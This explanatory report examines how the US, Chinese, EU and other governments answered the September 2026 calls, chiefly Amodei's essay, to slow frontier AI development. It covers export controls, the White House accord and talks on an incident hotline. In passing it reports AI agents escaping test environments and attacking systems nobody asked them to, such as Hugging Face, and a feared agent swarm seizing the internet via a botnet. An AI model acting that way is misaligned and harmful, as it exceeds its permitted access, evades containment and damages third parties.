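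These texts differ in legal force. The EU's AI Act is law, and the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The British and American institutes mostly depend on voluntary access from companies. China's framework is guidance, but the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said in a state television interview that regulators could use it as a yardstick for companies (杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). It could also become binding fairly quickly. TC260 drafted a plan for technical standards four months after the first framework, and some of those standards, on labeling AI-generated content, were in force by the following autumn.

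A binding rule achieves little if nobody can check compliance. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a center under China's internet regulator, told state media that the country still lacked adequate routine testing for poisoned training data, hidden access points in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. In Europe, to fine a company for ignoring loss of control, the Commission would have to show that the company had assessed the risk badly, which is harder than showing that it had filed no assessment. It would be stronger evidence of a government's priorities if it delayed a profitable domestic model because testers could not reliably shut it down.

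## How countries answered the September 2026 calls to slow down

Governments had agreed on four AI summit declarations, none of which committed them to slowing AI development. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay asking for a slowdown, and politicians in Washington and officials in Beijing responded within days. Neither government embraced the idea. American politicians argued that slowing down would help China, while Chinese state media argued that the plan was a way to hold China back.

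### What Amodei asked for

The essay came four days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces Coxon's first post on X, which had 172 million views.

Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. AI had been helping to build the next generation of AI since about the summer, which was making progress much faster, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from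 them about these dangers. He argued that an extra year or two of research could now greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei asked AI companies to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. He noted that some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

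In the essay, Amodei also demanded that the United States "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He wanted the government to stop chip smuggling, keep Chinese companies from remotely using data centers abroad, and act against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of another developer's model. The stated aim was to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", according to *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (People's Daily Online, 2026), a reprint from the state-run Global Times. Yet Amodei also wrote that a worldwide slowdown would require cooperation with China.

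Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) reports that Musk replied "Dario is right" within hours and that Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps. According to Global Times, Anthropic pays SpaceX, which Musk runs, about $1.25 billion a month. That gives Musk a financial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, though not an obvious reason to want slower development. By September 14, the call had reached the South African technology press, where Gibson's *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026) described it as gaining traction.

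### The first replies

The table combines an Associated Press (AP) report with remarks by American officials. ABC News published the AP report as *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Reuters reported the officials' remarks, and *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) repeated them in Global Times.

| Who | When | On slowing down | On the other country |
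|---|---|---|---|
| President Trump | September 13 | Played down calls for the government to step in | The US is ahead of China, and "whoever wins AI, wins" |
| Global Times, in an editorial | September 13 | Dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook" | The essay is full of measures to contain China |
| Guo Jiakun, Chinese Foreign Ministry | September 14 | No direct answer | Confrontation and "vicious competition" serve nobody |
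| House Speaker Mike Johnson | September 15 | No moratorium, and companies can regulate themselves | A moratorium would cost the US its edge over China |
| Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | By September 16 | AI companies should be accountable for what they create | The US must stay ahead of China |

Johnson rejected a moratorium, but Amodei had not asked for one. Under Amodei's plan, companies would keep training models, and he claimed they could do so without giving up the American lead. Johnson disagreed with him more directly in saying that companies can regulate themselves, because Amodei wanted governments to require outside evaluators at every frontier developer. Bessent's remark about accountability is more compatible with regulation, though he didn't endorse any particular rules in it.

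### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement by six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026) adds that it contains four layers of controls and audits and leaves open making them law. Courts can't enforce a "morally binding" promise, though breaking one can embarrass a company.

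The accord gave Amodei part of what he wanted. He wrote in his November essay that the accord advocated steps similar to his proposal for evaluators inside companies. But its reported terms cover how companies check their own work and do not address how fast they improve their models. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

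In December, Reuters reported the first deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and minimum standards for internal controls were due a month later. The American government had therefore moved toward more checking within three months of the essay, but it still rejected the idea in the essay's title.

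### What Beijing actually said

China's Foreign Ministry neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown. At the briefing on September 14, a reporter asked in one question about the call by Amodei, Altman and Musk to slow down and about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. Guo replied that all parties should work together to make AI open, inclusive and beneficial. AP quoted him as condemning "fearmongering". The Chinese phrase, in Xinhua's *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (2026), is closer to "spreading all kinds of threat narratives", which could refer to warnings about China, AI or both.

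Chinese news organizations resolved the ambiguity differently. Xinhua's headline refers to narratives of an "AI threat". State television presented the question as being about American companies that call Chinese AI a threat, according to a short item by the business news outlet Yicai, *外交部：散播各种威胁叙事 只会干扰人工智能全球治理进程* (2026). The item does not mention that American executives had called for a slowdown. Qi, by contrast, treated Guo's words as a reply to the "slow down" narrative.

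Much of Guo's reply also repeated what Chinese officials had said before Amodei's essay. Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026) reports that another ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, warned on June 5 against AI becoming an "arena of confrontation". Guo's statement is therefore weak evidence of what Chinese officials thought about Amodei's plan specifically.

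Stan reports that China's commerce ministry gave a harsher official reply, calling the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony", but this is probably a mistake. Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) shows the ministry using nearly the same words about American accusations of distillation on September 9, three days before the essay. AP also links the commerce ministry's remarks to distillation and only the Foreign Ministry's remarks to Amodei. The mistake makes the government's own response look much more hostile than it was.

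The strongest criticism came from Global Times and at least ten Chinese experts it quoted in three articles. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, called Amodei's proposals "groundless" and "hostile". In Qi's article, the telecommunications expert Ma Jihua predicted that no company would really slow down, because each wanted the others to slow down while it carried on. The newspaper chose these experts, so their agreement doesn't show how common such views are among Chinese specialists.

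### Why it looked like containment

Amodei's demand for chip controls gave Chinese readers a straightforward reason to see the plan as containment. The example below uses invented numbers to show why. Chinese and American AI each improve by some number of points a year, and the United States starts five points ahead.

| | American progress per year | Chinese progress per year | American lead after three years |
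|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Only the United States slows down | 6 | 10 | −7 |
| Both slow down equally | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Both slow down, and China also loses access to chips | 6 | 4 | 11 |

Trump and Johnson were worried that China would end up ahead (the second row). Beijing had reason to worry that China would slow down and fall further behind (the fourth row). Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American research organization, told AP that the obvious question for Beijing was what cooperating with the United States on safety would look like while the United States was restricting China's computing power.

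Besides helping the United States win, the export controls in Amodei's plan could let American companies slow down without an agreement. If chip shortages alone held China to six points a year, the companies could slow to the same speed and keep their lead. Amodei told CBS that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down. The controls could therefore make a slowdown acceptable in Washington, but they also made it look hostile in Beijing. In November, Amodei restated his third step as pursuing coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", which does not resolve this conflict.

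Distrust of Amodei's motives and dislike of his views on China were also reasons for hostility, and many Americans shared them. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. After Amodei told CBS that he had "a hawkish position on China", *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) accused him of agitating for an AI Cold War.

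Disagreement about the danger seems to explain less. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen who used to work with Amodei, told Global Times that companies have an incentive to make AI seem more dangerous than it is, but also warned that people should take the long-term risks seriously. The head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI "security risks", though the Chinese word for "security" probably covers safety as well. China's newest safety framework, published that month, describes incidents much like the one that alarmed Amodei.

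A Chinese expert can accept concerns about AI safety and still want rapid progress. In Hong Kong on December 2, the computer scientist Gao Wen said, "Development is paramount." China's safety framework also combines warnings with a call for innovation.

The experts in Qi's article argued that the companies' "slow down" and the politicians' "no moratorium" came from the same wish to contain China. If both slowing down and carrying on count as containment, the slowdown itself can't be what makes a position hostile. The two positions share the aim of staying ahead.

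Nobody can measure how much each cause contributed, because the request for a slowdown, the request for chip controls, an American messenger with shares to sell and a dispute about distillation all reached Beijing in the same week. Each may have made the reaction more hostile, but a single case shows only their combined effect.

Senior Chinese scientists such as Andrew Yao have signed warnings as serious as Amodei's, including the 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence. This suggests that a serious warning alone does not deter them, although many of those texts had Chinese co-authors, which may also explain why they signed. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, would make a closer comparison. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, but did not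 ask for chip controls. If Chinese state media treated that statement much more favorably than Amodei's essay, his demand for chip controls would be a likely reason, but so would the difference in who was speaking and the worse U.S.-China relations in September.

The US and Chinese governments had access to the same reports of AI agents escaping their tests, but neither supported the slowdown Amodei called for. In this case, shared evidence of danger was not enough to produce agreement.

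### Who would gain from a slowdown

The agreement of three rivals made the call more impressive, but it resembled agreements that competition law normally forbids. Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion a year training new models, mainly because the other does. If they agree to train half as many, each saves about $5 billion and loses no customers to the other. Both would gain even if AI were perfectly safe.

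Critics also expect safety rules to protect the leading companies. Liu Dian of Fudan University argued in Global Times that large companies can afford testing and audits, while smaller ones would struggle. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, wrote, "Stop pretending the motive for slowdown is purely altruistic," and called the proposal regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. The strength of this objection depends on which companies the rules cover. Amodei proposed them for frontier companies, so most start-ups might escape the costs. Chinese developers of free models close to the frontier would be more likely to face them, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic faces growing competition from those models.

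The timing also raised suspicion. Global Times noted that the essay appeared a day after the disclosure of a planned share sale that could raise $100 billion and value Anthropic at about $2 trillion. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a research institute in Beijing, suggested that Anthropic could present slower revenue growth as responsible leadership. But the essay also came four days after Coxon's resignation, so it could just as well have been a response to public alarm. A promise to slow down may also put off investors who are paying for rapid growth.

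Some of the newspaper's other evidence is weaker than it looks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra before Altman endorsed the slowdown, so the release doesn't show that he broke his word. Anthropic has signed contracts for computing power, including one with Amazon worth more than $100 billion over ten years. These show that it expects to need many more chips, but it could use them to serve customers as well as to train stronger models. The newspaper's best point, from The Wall Street Journal, was that Anthropic had urged others to slow down without slowing its own work.

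Ma's prediction that no company would slow down was too strong. In the second essay, on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. But it continued its smaller-scale research.

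The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic could still lose customers during the six weeks while its rivals worked as before, so the delay isn't necessarily the cheap publicity a skeptic might call it. This risk is why Amodei wants all frontier developers to slow down together.

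Karpf asked whether the AI industry should police itself, even if Amodei's concern was genuine. In the second essay, Amodei outlined a possible law with risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Such a law would give elected politicians more say over the pace of AI development, but American leaders had shown little interest in having that say.

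### The EU and other governments

The European Commission has focused on scrutinizing AI companies rather than slowing AI development. In October, The Next Web reported that the Commission was asking Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that their AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

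These plans deal with the same kind of incident, though they are not a reply to Amodei. Two of the companies whose leaders had asked for a slowdown could now face penalties for problems they had helped make public. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If the Commission defeated that argument, it could make the companies contain their agents better, but the companies could still train new models as fast as before.

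Britain, France, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states have different interests from the two leading AI powers, so the American and Chinese replies are a poor guide to theirs. Most frontier developers in democratic countries are American, so the British or Japanese government could support Amodei's second step with little harm to its own industry. India would find a slowdown harder to endorse because its guidelines put innovation ahead of caution. In all six Western countries that Public First polled that week, more voters favored a pause than carrying on.

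### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi had agreed to an official dialogue on AI before Amodei published his essay, so the essay did not prompt it. China's commerce ministry mentioned the agreement on September 9, in a statement where it also threatened countermeasures over distillation. The essay came out less than two weeks before the two leaders were due to meet on September 24, with AI governance among the expected topics.

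During Xi's state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed this in a footnote to the November essay. If a swarm of American AI agents escaped a test and attacked Chinese power companies, for example, officials in Washington could use the hotline to tell Beijing that the attack was an accident.

A hotline is much easier to agree on than a slowdown. Trump can support one and still want to win the AI race, and Xi can support one without accepting U.S. chip controls. A hotline also doesn't require either government to reveal how quickly its country's companies are improving their models. Verifying a slowdown would, and China would have to share that information while the United States was still trying to deny it chips.
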